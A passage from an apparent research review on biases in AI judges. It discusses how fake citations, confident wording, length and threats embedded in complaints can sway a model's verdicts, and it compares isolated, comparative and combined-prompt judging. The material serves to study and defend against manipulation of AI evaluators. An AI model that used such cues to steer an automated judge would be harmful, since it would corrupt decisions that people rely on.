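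A more serious limitation is that the gains in accuracy may reflect better judgment, overcorrection or both. In the authority examples, the researchers added fake citations only to the wrong answers. A judge that simply rejected the answer with citations would get every one of these examples right, but it would get them all wrong if the citations supported the right answers. The researchers built the tests of confident wording and professional formatting in the same way.

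A fair test would put the cue on right and wrong answers equally often and include pairs without it. Self-debiasing costs more than a reminder because it takes extra calls to the model, whereas a reminder adds only a few words.

### Judging similar texts together

Bohnet and colleagues found that employers relied less on gender when they compared two candidates than when they considered one at a time. Language models also respond differently when they can compare. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) had GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 rate the emotional effect of different outcomes. The models saw each outcome alone, one at a time with the earlier ones in view, or all together in a list. When they could compare outcomes, the relationship between their ratings and the size of the outcomes was closer to linear.

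A model might spread its ratings out when it rates a list, whatever the items are. The condition that showed earlier outcomes helps to rule this out, because the model still rated outcomes one at a time. The experiment shows that comparison changes ratings, but it can't show whether comparison makes them more accurate, because feelings about outcomes have no correct rating.

Comparing two versions of a text also doesn't necessarily remove a cue's influence. Tapwal and colleagues found that signs of length and confidence could sway a judge's choice even between identical summaries. A judge that sees a complaint with and without its threat might likewise favor one version even though the merits are the same in both.

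Combining several tasks in one prompt can have other side effects. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) had 12 AI judges rate texts on criteria such as truthfulness and safety, either all at once or in separate prompts. When the judges also had to give reasons, separate prompts lowered their macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that weights each possible verdict equally, by an average of 3 points. Without reasons, the difference was 0.2 points. Asking for reasons in the combined prompt helped most with judges that often gave invalid answers, partly because more of their answers became valid. These results concern several criteria for one text, not several versions of it, but they show that a combined prompt can improve scores without making the judge less biased.

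For complaints, it therefore seems safer to have the AI judge each version in a separate session and let ordinary software compare the verdicts. Suppose an assistant judges 1,000 complaints with threats, then judges copies without them, and 80 verdicts change. If the threats are irrelevant and the copies are otherwise faithful, at least one verdict in each of those 80 pairs is wrong. Some would have changed on a second run anyway, but an unstable verdict is also a good reason for a person to review the complaint. The organisation could withhold the assistant's recommendation from the reviewer, since the threat may have influenced it.
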